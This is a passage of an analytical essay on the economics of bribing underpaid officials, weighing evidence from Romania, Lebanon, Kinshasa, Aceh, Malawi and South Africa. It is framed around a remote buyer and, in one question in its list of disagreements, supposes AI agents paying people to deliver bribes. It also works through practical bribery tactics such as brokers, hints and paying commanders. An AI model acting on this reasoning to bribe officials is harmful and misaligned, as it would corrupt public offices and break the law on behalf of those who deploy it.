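| 2 | $33,333 | $66,667 | 33% |
| 4 | $20,000 | $80,000 | 20% |
| 8 | $11,111 | $88,889 | 11% |

With four officials, the total price rises from one half to four fifths, and only one buyer in five goes ahead. The officials also do worse, together earning an average of $16,000 per would-be buyer, compared with the $25,000 a single official would have earned. None of them has a reason to charge less, because most of the gain from the extra business would go to the other three.

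Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested this reasoning on trucks to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh. Their surveyors rode along on 304 trips and observed more than 6,000 illegal payments. Over the same period, the government was withdrawing more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh under a peace agreement. On the road to the town of Meulaboh, checkpoints inside the province fell from about 30 a trip to between two and three.

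No troops had left the neighbouring province of North Sumatra, but officers at checkpoints there began to charge more. For each 10% fall in the number of checkpoints on the route, the average bribe in North Sumatra rose by roughly 5% to 8%. A single authority setting all the bribes would have raised the average by the full 10%, to recover everything the closed checkpoints had collected, so the officers were probably setting prices separately. Some of Olken and Barron's estimates for total payments are closer to what a single authority would do, but they are imprecise. The payments were mostly extortion, so the study is evidence about how officials set prices, not about which unlawful acts they would sell.

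The formula assumes that officials announce their prices in advance and keep to them. If each official names a price only when the buyer arrives, buyers can do even worse. Lambert-Mogiliansky, Majumdar and Radner (2005), in *Strategic analysis of petty corruption*, prove that no project gets approved when a single applicant must pass two or more such officials once each, in a fixed order.

Suppose projects are worth up to $100 and applicants expect two officials to charge $30 each. Only people with projects worth at least $60 will apply. The second official knows this, and knows the first $30 is already spent, so can safely demand $60. Applicants who foresee this expect to pay $90 in all, and only those with projects worth at least $90 apply. The second official can then demand $90, which brings the total to $120, more than any project is worth, so nobody applies.

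The trade in bribes can survive if officials expect repeat business. In the longer version of the model, applicants stay away for a time after an official overcharges, so officials who care enough about future bribes don't overcharge. That works only if later applicants hear about the overcharging. A buyer with something to hide is unlikely to tell them, though a broker might.

Relying on more officials also creates more chances of failure. If each of eight officials keeps a promise 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight do so only 43% of the time. For all eight to do so 90% of the time, each would have to be reliable almost 99% of the time.

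A rich buyer who values the approvals at $1 million will pay $80,000 without much hesitation, although officials may charge such a buyer more. Olken and Barron found that officers charged more to drivers with newer trucks or valuable cargo. A buyer who can withstand failures might also try again. If each attempt has a 43% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 82% of the time. Repeated attempts work much better for buying permits than for buying silence, because an official who breaks a promise to stay silent may bring in the police, and there may be no second attempt.

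There can also be fewer sellers than offices. Under organised corruption, a superior who controls several posts could sell the approvals from all of them together, which would bring the total back towards one half. Lambert-Mogiliansky and colleagues also note that later officials can't demand more if applicants make the final offers and officials can only accept or refuse, though they think real officials usually name the price. A working market in approvals can also serve unlawful projects well. In the version of their model where officials take as much in bribes as possible, no applicant bothers to meet the legal requirements.

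### An offer can give the buyer away

An official may not know there is anything to notice until someone offers a bribe. An offer from an unknown person abroad could therefore start an investigation.

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, set out the gamble with a driver who has run a red light and doesn't know whether the police officer is honest. A driver who offers nothing pays for the ticket, at a cost of c₁. An offer to a corrupt officer costs only the bribe, c₀, but an offer to an honest one leads to arrest, at a much higher cost of c₂. If q is the share of officers who are honest, an open offer is worth making only when

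q < (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀)

The same calculation applies to a remote buyer. Suppose that managing without the official's help would cost the buyer $20,000, and that being reported by the official would cost $200,000. At a price of $735, half of it for a broker, an offer makes sense only if fewer than 9.7% of officials would report it. Before the pay collapse, the same favour would have cost $2,940 and the limit would have been 8.7%. The price has fallen by three quarters, but the limit has risen by only one percentage point, and even a price of zero would raise it only to 10%.

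This may be the most useful result for the sceptics, because it separates the price of officials from the danger of approaching them. A collapse in pay makes offers safer only if it reduces the number of officials who would report one, or the harm a report would do.

An honest official who has gone unpaid for a year may refuse a bribe without reporting it, and the police may not act on a report. If a report cost the buyer only $40,000, the limit would rise from 9.7% to 49%. Pinker and colleagues also show that a hint can be safer than an open offer, because a corrupt officer will understand it and an honest one may be unable to prove what it meant. Strangers are probably worse at hinting than locals, since a hint depends on both people knowing how things are done.

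Overpaying has mixed effects. Lambsdorff and Teksoz write that an official weighs the money against the credit for denouncing whoever offered it, so a bigger bribe should lead to fewer reports. But an official on $100 a month who is offered $10,000 by a stranger also learns that the stranger has a great deal at stake. The official might ask for more, try to sell that information to someone else, or suspect a trap.

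Brokers are again part of the reply, because the person who approaches the official takes most of the immediate risk. A buyer beyond the reach of local police might lose only a shipment. Some evidence also suggests that officials seldom turn money down. Choi and Thum cite an FBI sting in New York State in which municipal officials accepted 105 of 106 bribes and refused the other because it was too small. However, the FBI had chosen officials it already suspected, so the result is weak evidence of how a randomly chosen official would react. The sting also gives officials a reason to be wary of strangers, since a person offering a bribe may be working for the police.

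### Where the two cases disagree

Someone who accepts every formula above could still take either side, because the answer depends on facts that theory cannot supply:

1. Do officials take more bribes when their real pay collapses, or do they mostly find other work, stay away or carry on honestly? If bribe-taking hardly changes, the first step of the case for a distant buyer fails.
2. Do bribed officials do what they were paid to do, and for how long? A buyer can live with some failures over permits but with very few over silence.
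3. How many officials can block or undo a purchase, and do they set their prices separately or answer to one superior who can sell for all of them?
4. Have buyers who never appeared in person obtained official acts, and if so, who vouched for them? Cases that depended on a trusted local broker would support the sceptics' account of how deals hold, and would also show that a remote buyer can get around the problem.
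5. How many officials would report an offer from a stranger, and does anyone act on such reports once the police and prosecutors are also unpaid?
6. Can AI agents obtain and keep enough money to pay people repeatedly, and will the people they hire knowingly carry a bribe?
7. Does paying officials properly again make them harder to buy, or have the brokers, habits and expectations that formed during the collapse outlasted it?

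## Whether officials take more bribes when their pay collapses

Cutting officials' pay probably leads some of them to take more bribes, at least where bribery is already common and bribe-takers still risk punishment. The effect is less certain when pay almost disappears, because the best studies cover a cut of a quarter or ordinary pay differences between departments and countries. Lebanese officials lost about nine-tenths of the dollar value of their salaries.

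### Comparisons between countries

Economists first asked whether countries that pay their officials badly are more corrupt. One of the most-cited comparisons is a 2001 article by Van Rijckeghem and Weder. It covered 31 countries between 1982 and 1994, according to the literature review in *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025). Van Rijckeghem and Weder measured civil service pay relative to manufacturing wages and took their corruption measure from an existing index.

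In a 2002 version of the work, Van Rijckeghem and Weder estimated that raising officials' relative pay by one to two points improved the corruption index by one point. Relative pay is one when officials earn the same as manufacturing workers. If the relationship also held for cuts, losing that entire wage would worsen the index by half a point to one point.

Economists disagree about how to read these results. The 2002 version put the pay needed to eradicate corruption at three to seven times the manufacturing wage, but a later paper cites the 2001 article for a figure of 19 times. Bris and colleagues list the article as finding no effect.

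The larger problem is that corruption might cause low pay rather than result from it, as Van Rijckeghem and Weder warned in 1997. Corrupt governments tend to be short of money, and they may think that officials already earn enough from bribes. Bris and colleagues mention a study of Soeharto's Indonesia in which McLeod argued that the regime kept salaries low to make public employees depend on corruption.

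Le, de Haan and Dietzenbacher (2013), in *Do Higher Government Wages Reduce Corruption?*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, so a country that has always been corrupt and always paid badly does not count as evidence that low pay causes corruption. Their pay data came from household and labour surveys between 1989 and 2010, and their corruption data came from expert ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. Their main analysis covered 76 countries.

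They found that pay matters more in poorer countries. By their estimates, raising officials' pay by one average manufacturing wage changes the corruption score by

−3.36 + 0.34 × ln(income per head)

At an income of $1,000 per head, corruption falls by one point. At $8,842 it falls by about a quarter of a point, and above that income the effect is not statistically significant. The method doesn't rule out the possibility that governments cut pay because corruption has grown. But Le and colleagues still found that higher pay went with less corruption when they used the previous year's pay.

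These estimates are hard to use to predict the effects of a collapse. In a country with an income of $3,000 per head, where officials earn 1.3 times the manufacturing wage (the average in the data), halving their relative pay would raise the corruption score by about 0.4 points. But Le and colleagues also found that corruption tends to rise as a country gets richer, possibly because there is more to steal or sell. If the crisis also cut income per head to $2,000, their equation would lower the score by about 0.4 points, canceling the effect of the pay cut. A slump may not simply reverse what happens during growth, so the equation may be unreliable here and corruption could still change.

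Relative pay is also an awkward measure of a collapse. If inflation halves the real wages of officials and factory workers alike, the ratio stays the same, although both may now struggle to buy food. *Money matters* tests the effect of relative pay separately from the effect of wages too low to live on. Higher pay relative to the national average went with less bribery. Support was weaker for the idea that corruption increases when wages fall below what a person needs to live on, and such a fall is closer to what happened in South Sudan.

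Other comparisons differ on the size of the effect and even its direction. An and Kweon (2017), in *Do higher government wages induce less corruption?*, found that raising government pay by the equivalent of one manufacturing wage reduced perceived corruption by a modest 0.26 units. The effect was clearer outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin (2023), in *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, concluded that the effect depends on how unequal pay is. In a simulation published by the Center for Global Development, doubling public pay lowers a corruption index from 0.74 to 0.52 in Albania but raises it from 0.65 to 0.88 in Brazil, where the gap between high and low pay is relatively wide.

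The table counts the studies that Bris and colleagues list, leaving out theory and descriptive case studies.

| Type of study | Higher pay, less corruption | Mixed result | No effect | Higher pay, more corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Data from one country | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Comparisons between countries | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

A count like this gives a study of 24 people the same weight as one with hundreds of thousands of observations. Still, the comparisons between countries give the least support to the idea that pay matters, but they also use the crudest measures, usually a national average for pay and people's impressions of corruption. Mishra, Subramanian and Topalova studied tariff evasion in India between 1987 and 2003, and Bris and colleagues list their study as finding no effect of customs officers' pay.

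### Romania's pay cut

On 7 May 2010, Romania's president announced a 25% pay cut for all public employees, starting on 1 July. In June, about 200,000 students took the baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam that largely decides university admission. *The Impact of an Unexpected Wage Cut on Corruption* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2014) used the exam to test whether public school staff sold more grades once they knew their pay would fall.

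Students pooled money to bribe invigilators to ignore cheating. Some also paid individually, often through a teacher or school principal. In return, staff might arrange for a generous marker, improve the student's paper or replace it with a copy of the correct answers. The press called it the "Xeroxed" exam. The going rate was €350 to pass one written test and €500 for the whole exam.

These bribes were collusive, which makes the study unusually relevant to a buyer who wants something unlawful.

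Private school staff did not have their pay cut, so Borcan and colleagues used private schools as the control group in a difference-in-differences analysis. They compared exam results from 2007 to 2010 in the 19 counties that had both public and private schools. The sample included more than 800 schools a year, about 6% of them private. They concentrated on the written Romanian test because every student takes it and it had changed little. Students from public and private schools sat in the same rooms in alphabetical order, so lax supervision would have helped both groups.

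In 2010 the average mark in public schools rose by 0.27 points, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the pass rate rose by 3.3 percentage points, both relative to private schools.

Better teaching can't easily explain this, because the announcement came only three weeks before the end of the school year. The effect appeared only in counties where people reported more unofficial payments in education, and it was concentrated among marks of 7 and above, which are good enough to compete for a university place. Markers who had stopped caring would more likely have let through students close to the pass mark. Prosecutions over the 2010 exam had 150 defendants, compared with almost none in earlier years.

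The result is still open to doubt because, in the unadjusted figures, more than half of the change in the gap between public and private schools came from private schools doing worse. Between 2009 and 2010, the pass rate rose from 91.7% to 94.5% in public schools and fell from 83.9% to 80.4% in private schools. The ministry also dropped some of the exam's other tests in 2010, so students may have worked harder on Romanian. Borcan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and that the economic slump may have encouraged corruption even without the pay cut.

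The timing helps distinguish between the theories of why officials take bribes. School staff had not yet lost any pay when the exam took place, so a shortfall in their latest salary does not explain the bribes. They may have wanted to save for the months ahead, resented the announcement, or decided that the job was no longer worth protecting. In the price formula, a 25% cut to the $1,000 salary would lower the official's price from $1,470 to about $860, assuming outside income stayed at $400.

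In theory, a pay cut could also reduce bribery. In a recession, an official who fears unemployment may become more careful. An official with a lower salary may also value future bribes more and avoid risking them, as in Niehaus and Sukhtankar's golden goose effect. If Borcan and colleagues are right that the pay cut in Romania caused bribery to increase, these motives were too weak to prevent it.

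The market for grades existed before the pay cut. When the government put cameras in exam rooms in 2011, the average pass rate fell from its usual level of around 80% to 44%, which suggests that cheating and bribery had inflated results for years. Principals had served on exam committees with colleagues from other schools and knew whom to ask. The Romanian case is therefore evidence that a pay cut can increase bribery where students, staff and go-betweens already know each other. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen in an honest office, or with a buyer whom nobody there has met.

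### Pay and the risk of getting caught

Pay can deter bribery only if the official might lose it. In the price formula, cutting monthly pay by $100 lowers the price of a bribe by $245 when the chance of dismissal is 5%, but by only $49 when it is 1%.

Bris and colleagues tested the link between pay and bribery in Hong Kong, where enforcement is strict. They used records from the Independent Commission Against Corruption, covering 90 government departments between 1974 and 2019. The public made 41,540 complaints about these departments, and courts convicted 933 officials. Bris and colleagues compared departments within the same year, so the law and the investigators were the same for all of them. Some jobs offer more chances to take bribes, and they tried to adjust for this by counting how often the commission had reviewed each department's procedures.

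When a department's average salary rose by 10%, prosecutions fell by 2%, convictions by 10% to 18%, and the total value of bribes that officials took or solicited by 4% to 5%. These changes came one to three years later. If a pay cut takes as long to have an effect, a study that stops after a few months will miss much of it.

Around 1997, when Britain returned Hong Kong to China, higher pay was no longer associated with less corruption. Before the handover, the public was unsure whether anti-corruption enforcement would change. It did not, and the association returned once people saw this. Bris and colleagues think expectations about enforcement may largely determine whether pay has an effect.

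*The influence of wages on public officials' corruptibility* (Van Veldhuizen, 2013) also found, in a laboratory experiment, that lower-paid officials took more bribes. Participants playing officials could accept a bribe and then choose whether to help the briber at a charity's expense. Low-paid officials accepted 91% of bribes and high-paid ones 38%, but the difference may depend on there being some chance of detection. Borcan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of a crackdown on corrupt purchasing in Buenos Aires hospitals. Higher wages were associated with lower prices for supplies when auditing was moderate, but made no significant difference when there was no auditing.

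This fits poorly with the finding by Le and colleagues that pay matters most in low-income countries, where detection is often less likely. They had considered that weaker detection might make pay matter less there. To explain the opposite result, they suggest that a government job in a poor country can be so much better than the alternatives that even a small chance of losing it matters, while many of the bribes on offer are small. Both findings could be right if enforcement in most poor countries is weak but not absent.

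When investigators also go unpaid, officials lose their salaries and taking bribes becomes much less risky, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. A buyer has little reason to care which change made an official willing to accept a smaller bribe, but it matters to a government deciding whether to spend its first available money on salaries or on investigators.

### Lebanon

Lebanese officials lost far more than Romanian teachers did. *Paying the Price* (Zoughaib, Atallah and Zoghaib, 2025) estimates that the average cost of a public employee fell from about $19,000 in 2019 to $2,000 in 2021, then recovered to $2,440 in 2022 and $5,300 in 2024. These figures include pensions and benefits, and they match a payroll of roughly 300,000 people, including retirees, so they show the scale of the loss rather than a clerk's take-home pay.

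Officials' pay in Lebanon fell relative to other people's incomes as well as in absolute terms. Personnel spending dropped from about 12% of GDP in 2018 to 3% in 2021. Both theories in *Money matters* predict that bribery would increase under these conditions.

The basic salary's share of officials' compensation also fell, from 94% in 2019 to 7% in May 2024, after a series of decrees added temporary assistance and transport allowances. Pension contributions still depend on the basic salary, so the threat of losing a pension remains weak even though officials have regained some of their monthly income.

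Pay recovered at very different rates across agencies. By 2024 the customs administration's personnel budget was 15 times its 2019 level, and the land registry's was 14 times. Zoughaib and colleagues attribute both increases to the government's need for revenue. Personnel budgets for judicial functions were seven times their earlier level, and those for oversight bodies, including the Court of Audit and the Higher Disciplinary Board, were only four times. These multiples are evidently in Lebanese pounds, which had lost about 99% of their value, so even the customs budget was probably well below its old level in dollars. The government also held about 40% of the 2024 personnel budget in reserves, so some departments may have received more than their budgets show.

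This pattern could leave customs officers better paid but less closely watched. Suppose the pay of the official with $300 of unofficial income recovers from $100 to $250 a month, while the chance of dismissal falls from 5% to 2%. The price of a bribe would drop from $368 to $294. A raise for customs alone would therefore not necessarily make its officers harder to bribe, though nobody has shown that the risk of dismissal in Lebanon fell by that much.

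The evidence on bribery is less precise than the evidence on pay. The head of Lebanon's public-sector watchdog reported a surge in bribery complaints. From late 2022, the authorities arrested more than a hundred vehicle registration staff, and offices closed. New arrests in August 2025 included brokers. By then, average spending per employee had been rising for several years but was still far below its pre-crisis level.

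The order of events is consistent with lost pay leading to more bribery, but also with investigators finally pursuing a long-standing trade. Corruption in Lebanon predates the crisis, and Zoughaib and colleagues describe decades of political interference and patronage hiring. A registry clerk arrested in 2022 may have been taking bribes since well before 2019.

Complaints and arrests also depend on how willing people are to report bribery and how hard the authorities look for it. In Hong Kong, corruption complaints tripled in the two years after the anti-corruption commission opened in 1974, as people came to trust it. Using complaints as a direct measure of bribery would have made the commission appear to have worsened the problem.

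Complaints are a poor guide to collusion because people who pay collusive bribes have little reason to complain. The arrests suggest that bribery had spread beyond a few individuals, since investigators implicated more than a hundred staff in one service. To show that the pay collapse caused the bribery, researchers would need to know how often drivers paid bribes at the same offices before 2019.

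### South Sudan and Yemen

The checkpoints in South Sudan provide some of the most direct evidence of badly paid officials taking money, but the evidence again lacks a comparison with what the same checkpoints collected when soldiers' salaries were still worth something. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the collapse in pay caused the payments. Commanders took a share, so soldiers on full pay might also have had to collect money to keep their posts. Most of the payments were extorted from drivers on lawful journeys, so they are stronger evidence that unpaid armed men will demand money than that such men will let forbidden cargo through.

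Some South Sudanese civil servants were still waiting for their pay in October 2026, so researchers could observe how unpaid officials behave rather than rely on memories of an earlier crisis.

Yemen's civil war allows a rough comparison between paid and unpaid officials. After the central bank split in 2016, many public employees in Houthi-held areas went without regular salaries, while the internationally recognised government kept paying many of those in its own territory. A difference in bribery between the two areas would be hard to attribute to pay, because they also have different rulers, taxes and courts. A better test would compare paid and unpaid employees under the same authority, such as in two offices at one port.

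### Bribes, absence and second jobs

Officials who lose their pay can also stop coming to work, resign or earn money elsewhere. Any of these can change the amount of bribery in an office even if no official becomes more corrupt.

Suppose an office has ten officials, two of whom take bribes. When pay collapses, four of the honest ones leave. The chance that a visitor meets a bribe-taker rises from 20% to 33%, though nobody has started taking bribes. If the remaining six then come in two days a week instead of five, and each sees as many visitors a day as before, the office takes 60% fewer bribes, but a visitor is still more likely to be asked for one than before the collapse. Researchers could therefore report that bribery had fallen or risen, depending on whether they counted bribes or surveyed visitors.

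From August 2021, Lebanon's government used emergency decrees to offer employees a transport allowance for each confirmed day at work, and in July 2022 it added a productivity allowance for those who attended at least three days a week. These payments may bring back officials who had stayed at home because they couldn't afford the journey. With more officials at work, the number of bribes could also rise simply because the office is open more often.

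Second jobs also complicate the theory, because they could make some officials less willing to take bribes and have no effect on others. An official who drives a taxi in the evenings can keep driving it after dismissal, so the extra income doesn't change how much the official would lose by being dismissed. An official who cares only about money would therefore take the same size of bribe as before. But one who takes bribes to feed a family may stop once the taxi brings in enough.

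Researchers can also estimate bribery from unexplained spending. Borcan and colleagues describe a study in Ukraine by Gorodnichenko and Sabirianova Peter, who found that public employees earned much less than private ones but consumed about as much. They concluded that bribery made up the difference. This method can estimate hidden income across a whole workforce, but it depends on ruling out other undeclared earnings. It also can't distinguish an official who sells illegal permits from one who extorts money for legal ones.

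### Data that would settle the question

The ideal study would follow the same officials before, during and after a loss of pay. It would record what each was actually paid every month and, separately, their attendance, resignations and other work. To measure bribes, researchers could ask the people who pay them, as Sequeira and Djankov did with clearing agents in Maputo, and note whether each payment bought something the payer was entitled to. The containers of smuggled goods that they left out would be the most informative for this question.

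It would also need a similar group of officials who kept their pay. Zoughaib and colleagues compared the budgets of 133 Lebanese departments and found very uneven recoveries, which could provide this comparison. But the government favoured customs because it collects revenue, and customs officers also have unusually good opportunities to take bribes. If bribery there stayed high after the raise, it would be hard to tell whether higher pay had failed to reduce it or officers just had more chances to take bribes. Accidental differences in pay would be more useful, such as a banking error that delayed salaries in one office but not another. Short delays would show how officials respond to a missed payday, but not how they behave after a year without pay.

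Researchers would also have to measure enforcement, ideally by how often officials who take bribes lose their jobs. The Hong Kong results suggest that researchers should follow the same offices for at least three years.

The size of bribes would help show which explanation is right. If officials become cheaper because they have less to lose, bribes should become smaller in real terms and more numerous, and people with little at stake should start paying them. If officials are instead trying to replace a lost income, they may demand more from each person, and some people will give up rather than pay. In an office where honest staff have left, the share of visitors who pay could rise even though the remaining officials behave as before. Only the first pattern would mean that a buyer with little money could now afford officials who used to be too expensive.

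## What a bribed official can deliver, and for how long

An official who takes a bribe may not be able to deliver what the buyer paid for, because a superior can overrule a favourable decision and a colleague who received nothing can still carry out the inspection. A buyer therefore has to pay whoever controls the outcome. Economists have looked at this most closely in Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where police officers at road junctions collected small bribes but their commanders' stations took in most of the money.

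### Kinshasa's traffic police

For *The Real State* (2022), Sanchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues recorded bribes in one of the city's two traffic police battalions in June and July 2015. They had spent three years getting to know people inside the agency, and 160 people helped them gather the data. Thirty observers from the city's transport division watched from street corners, each following one officer a day. Inside the stations, the judicial police officers, who alone could charge a driver, were paid to write down the details of each negotiation. Staff of a separate fine collection agency in the same stations filled in the same form, and neither group knew the other was reporting. Supervisors then checked the forms against the register each station used to divide up its bribes. The data cover 13,254 encounters at junctions and 3,345 negotiations at stations.

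Street officers were officially supposed to keep traffic moving and to take drivers who broke the traffic code to the station, where a judicial officer could charge them. In practice, commanders gave each team of four a daily quota of drivers to bring in, 6.5 on average. In return, the officers could collect bribes for themselves at the junction, mostly a toll of 50 cents. At the station, a judicial officer would threaten the driver with a charge and then negotiate a bribe to drop it.

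An average station received between 17 and 18 drivers a day. About 11 of them paid a bribe that day and about two paid a fine. The average bribe was $20 and the average fine $46, so even a guilty driver usually did better by bribing. Many drivers may not have been guilty. More than half of the accusations were of offences that nobody could check afterwards, such as dangerous manoeuvres, and the fine collection staff called some of them "fantasy infractions".

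| Source of money | Average per station each month | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Official fines | $2,995 | The state |
| Bribes at junctions | $4,451 | Street officers |
| Bribes at the station | $7,667 | The commander and judicial officers |

Bribes made up roughly four-fifths of the total, and drivers paid 63% of them at the station. After passing some money upwards, a commander or judicial officer made an average of about $2,572 a month from bribes, 13 times a teacher's wage. Three-quarters of commanders paid a more senior official, typically about $124 a month. One commander described needing an "umbrella", a superior who would protect against accusations in return for an envelope.

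Commanders could not dismiss street officers, but they could take away the vest an officer needed to work or move the officer to a "sterile" junction, where few cars passed. One officer was supposed to pay a colonel's relative $500 a week for a junction that turned out to be sterile. The officer could not keep up the payments and lost the position.

To measure the quota's effects, Sanchez de la Sierra and colleagues encouraged commanders, on randomly chosen days, to ask a team for no more than half its usual number of drivers. They compensated the commanders for the lost income, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. With lower quotas, officers spent less time away from their junctions and traffic moved better. By the researchers' estimates, the quota caused 65% of the traffic jams at these junctions and almost all the accidents. Each extra driver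 in the quota also increased uncheckable accusations six times as much as checkable ones.

Street officers did not take more bribes when the quota fell, so the agency's total bribe income went down. Many drivers didn't carry enough cash to settle at the junction, and an officer who took large sums in public risked arrest by another authority. The station could collect money that an officer working alone could not, so organised corruption earned more than individual corruption would have and did more harm to the public. The size of the harm is less certain, because the experiment reduced the quota without abolishing it, and figures for a city with no quota are an extrapolation.

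### Superiors and protectors

A bribe paid only to a street officer in Kinshasa bought a driver passage through one junction. The officer could not drop a charge once the driver had reached the station. The officer also had a quota to fill, so sparing one driver meant finding another.

Some drivers had a "protector", usually a senior police or army officer, whom they phoned during the negotiation. Sanchez de la Sierra and colleagues found that 23% of the drivers brought to a station had one. Of these, 58% paid a bribe, averaging $15, while 71% of the other drivers paid, averaging $24. The expected bribe was therefore about $9 with a protector and $17 without. Drivers with protectors also paid official fines less often. The phone call may not explain the whole difference, because protectors were not randomly assigned, and taxi drivers, who seldom had one, were profitable targets for other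 reasons.

Protection sometimes took the form of force. Several observers described an incident in which a traffic officer quarrelled with a soldier over the soldier's motorbike. The next day the soldier came back with armed colleagues, who threw the officer into a jeep and drove off. Bribing the officer's commander would not have helped the officer much, and a buyer who relies on a bribed policeman faces the same problem if someone better armed objects.

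The price formula gives a rough estimate of what people at different levels would want for one risky favour. It assumes here that they could all earn a teacher's wage of about $198 elsewhere, faced a 5% chance of dismissal and had no fine to fear. A street officer, with $69 a month in wages and about $345 in bribes, would want about $530. The average commander or judicial officer, with about $100 in wages and $2,572 in bribes, would want about $6,060. The people who controlled the outcome were expensive to bribe despite their very low official pay, because they had so much unofficial income to lose.

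Bribing a commander costs more than bribing a single official, but the commander can give orders to several officials at once and punish those who disobey. The deal may also last longer. Suppose each official, including the commander, has a 2% chance of leaving the post every month. A deal with one commander then has a 78% chance of surviving for a year, compared with 38% for a deal that depends on four separate officials. The buyer doesn't have to start again when the commander's subordinates change, but loses the whole arrangement if the commander leaves.

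A buyer who tries to save money by paying only a subordinate may find that the commander learns of the deal and wants a share. In later work on the same agency, the researchers found that commanders took 30% of extra income their officers received, but almost only when the money left some teams better off than others, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Commanders who pay an "umbrella" are in the same position one level up.

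Whether the office is organised in this way therefore matters a great deal to a remote buyer. In an organised office, one payment to the right person might be enough, but a stranger has to identify that person, and the official at the counter has a strong incentive to claim to be them. The 2024 version of the Kinshasa study by Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues describes a coalition of street officers, managers and judicial officers. The organisation chart would have shown the buyer their ranks, but not who shared money with whom or which general would answer the telephone.

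### Truck bribes in Aceh

Truckers in the Indonesian province of Aceh paid bribes to officials who mostly set their own prices. When checkpoints in Aceh closed, officers in neighbouring North Sumatra charged more. During Olken and Barron's survey, the average number of checkpoints per trip on the Meulaboh road fell by 65%, from 42.5 to 15. If their estimates hold over that whole fall, the average bribe at each remaining checkpoint would have risen by 75% to 130%, and drivers' total checkpoint payments would have fallen by only 18% to 38%.

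So a weak state with few working offices isn't necessarily cheap for a buyer. The remaining officials can charge more because the missing ones no longer collect. Having fewer checkpoints did save money, but much less than one would expect from the number of checkpoints alone.

Officers near the end of a journey also had more bargaining power. Suppose a trip is worth $100 to the driver, and each officer splits evenly with the driver whatever is still at stake. At the last checkpoint, the whole $100 depends on getting through, so the officer takes $50. The officer at the previous checkpoint knows the driver will have to pay that $50, so he takes half of the remaining $50, or $25. In Olken and Barron's data on trips in both directions, bribes rose as trucks approached their destination.

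Officers at the checkpoints mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments, so the weigh stations are better evidence of what a buyer with something to hide could get. Attendants there were supposed to ticket any truck more than 5% over the weight limit and make the driver unload the excess. In the survey, 84% of trucks were over that threshold, but attendants ticketed only 3% of them. The other overweight drivers paid a bribe and kept going. The bribe rose by only 36 cents on average for each extra ton.

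Officials at one station sold a range of coupons, each combining a fixed payment with a further charge, and drivers chose among them before setting out. The officials apparently kept a promise they had been paid for in advance, which in theory is hard to arrange. But the trade was routine and open, the same trucks came back regularly, and a driver who was cheated could warn the others, advantages that a one-off buyer with an unusual request doesn't have.

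A weigh station attendant also needs only a few minutes to overlook an overweight truck, and has nothing to keep quiet about after it leaves. Longer arrangements were more exposed to publicity. In April 2006 Olken and Barron presented early results at a press conference, and a local newspaper made them its lead story for four days. About two weeks later the police raided an illegal checkpoint, and the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter. The size of the fall depends on the estimation method, but evidently some officials who had collected money for years stopped once the public was watching.

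### Documents in Malawi and South Africa

Officials also sell documents in countries that have kept paying them. AllAfrica's *Malawi* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the country's Ombudsman, Grace Malera, concluded that a "highest bidder principle" had replaced lawful procedure in the immigration department. Passport applicants waited a long time unless they paid. Middlemen known as "dobadobas" worked with some officers and charged extra for speed. Malera also blamed political interference, poor leadership, staff shortages and obsolete computer systems. The head of the department accepted her recommendations.

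The Nation found that officers were demanding 100,000 to 300,000 kwacha to release a passport and sharing the money among those who processed and printed it. Because one payment covered everyone who handled the document, the buyer did not have to negotiate with each of them. Most of these applicants were probably entitled to a passport, so officers were extorting money from them for speed. *Ombudsman Immigration Dept probe shapes up*, a later article in the same newspaper, reports that the Ombudsman's inquiry also looked into the issuing of diplomatic passports to people who were not eligible for them.

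Malawi's Anti-Corruption Bureau has confirmed much less. It reviewed 21 complaints about the department, passed most of them to the police as theft, and kept nine. It had concluded three of those, with evidence pointing to four officers. In June, Malawi24 (2026) reported the arrest of a more senior official, a former head of permits, over the processing of employment permits. The case was an accusation at that point, but a head of permits could both sell an approval and make sure subordinates did not obstruct it.

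Evidence of collusion is clearer in South Africa, where the Special Investigating Unit (2026), a state anti-corruption agency, found that salaried officials had sold permits and visas to people who did not qualify. Payments for unlawful asylum permits and visas ranged from 500 to 3,000 rand. Four officials who each earned less than 25,000 rand a month had received deposits totalling 16.3 million rand. Split equally, that is more than 13 years' salary each. The unit has not traced every deposit to a permit, so the total is an upper estimate of what the four made from selling permits.

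The prices were very low for officials who were still being paid. Suppose an official earned 25,000 rand a month, could earn half as much elsewhere, and had no other unofficial income. Under the price formula, this official would accept 3,000 rand only if the chance of dismissal were below half a percent. Any regular bribe income would make the post more valuable and lower that threshold further. Either these officials thought they were almost certain to get away with it, or they did not weigh the risk as the formula assumes. Either way, a regular salary did little to keep the price up.

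Some of the South African officials also delivered before they were paid. One official approved a permit on 20 December, and 3,000 rand arrived the next day. This suggests that the official trusted whoever was arranging the payments. The unit describes intermediaries who collected money from applicants, so the official may have trusted an intermediary without ever meeting the applicant.

A permit can also remain useful long after the official stops cooperating. South African law lets asylum seekers stay while they appeal, up to the Constitutional Court, even if their claims have no merit. A single bribe at the start may therefore give the permit holder years of lawful residence.

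Buyers sometimes get a forgery. One man paid an agent 3,000 rand in 2018 for a permanent residence permit that had the wrong fonts, misspelt stamps and reference numbers that did not exist in the department's records. He used it to get a job at a provincial development corporation and rose to chief financial officer. A whistleblower exposed him in 2023, and a court later convicted him. The forgery had worked for about five years because nobody compared it with the records.

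Malawi's immigration department said in August 2026 that middlemen had defrauded passport applicants, some of whom had paid more than 600,000 kwacha. allAfrica quotes the department as convinced that some of those involved were working with its officers. A remote buyer, who could not go to the office to complain, would be an easy victim of such fraud.

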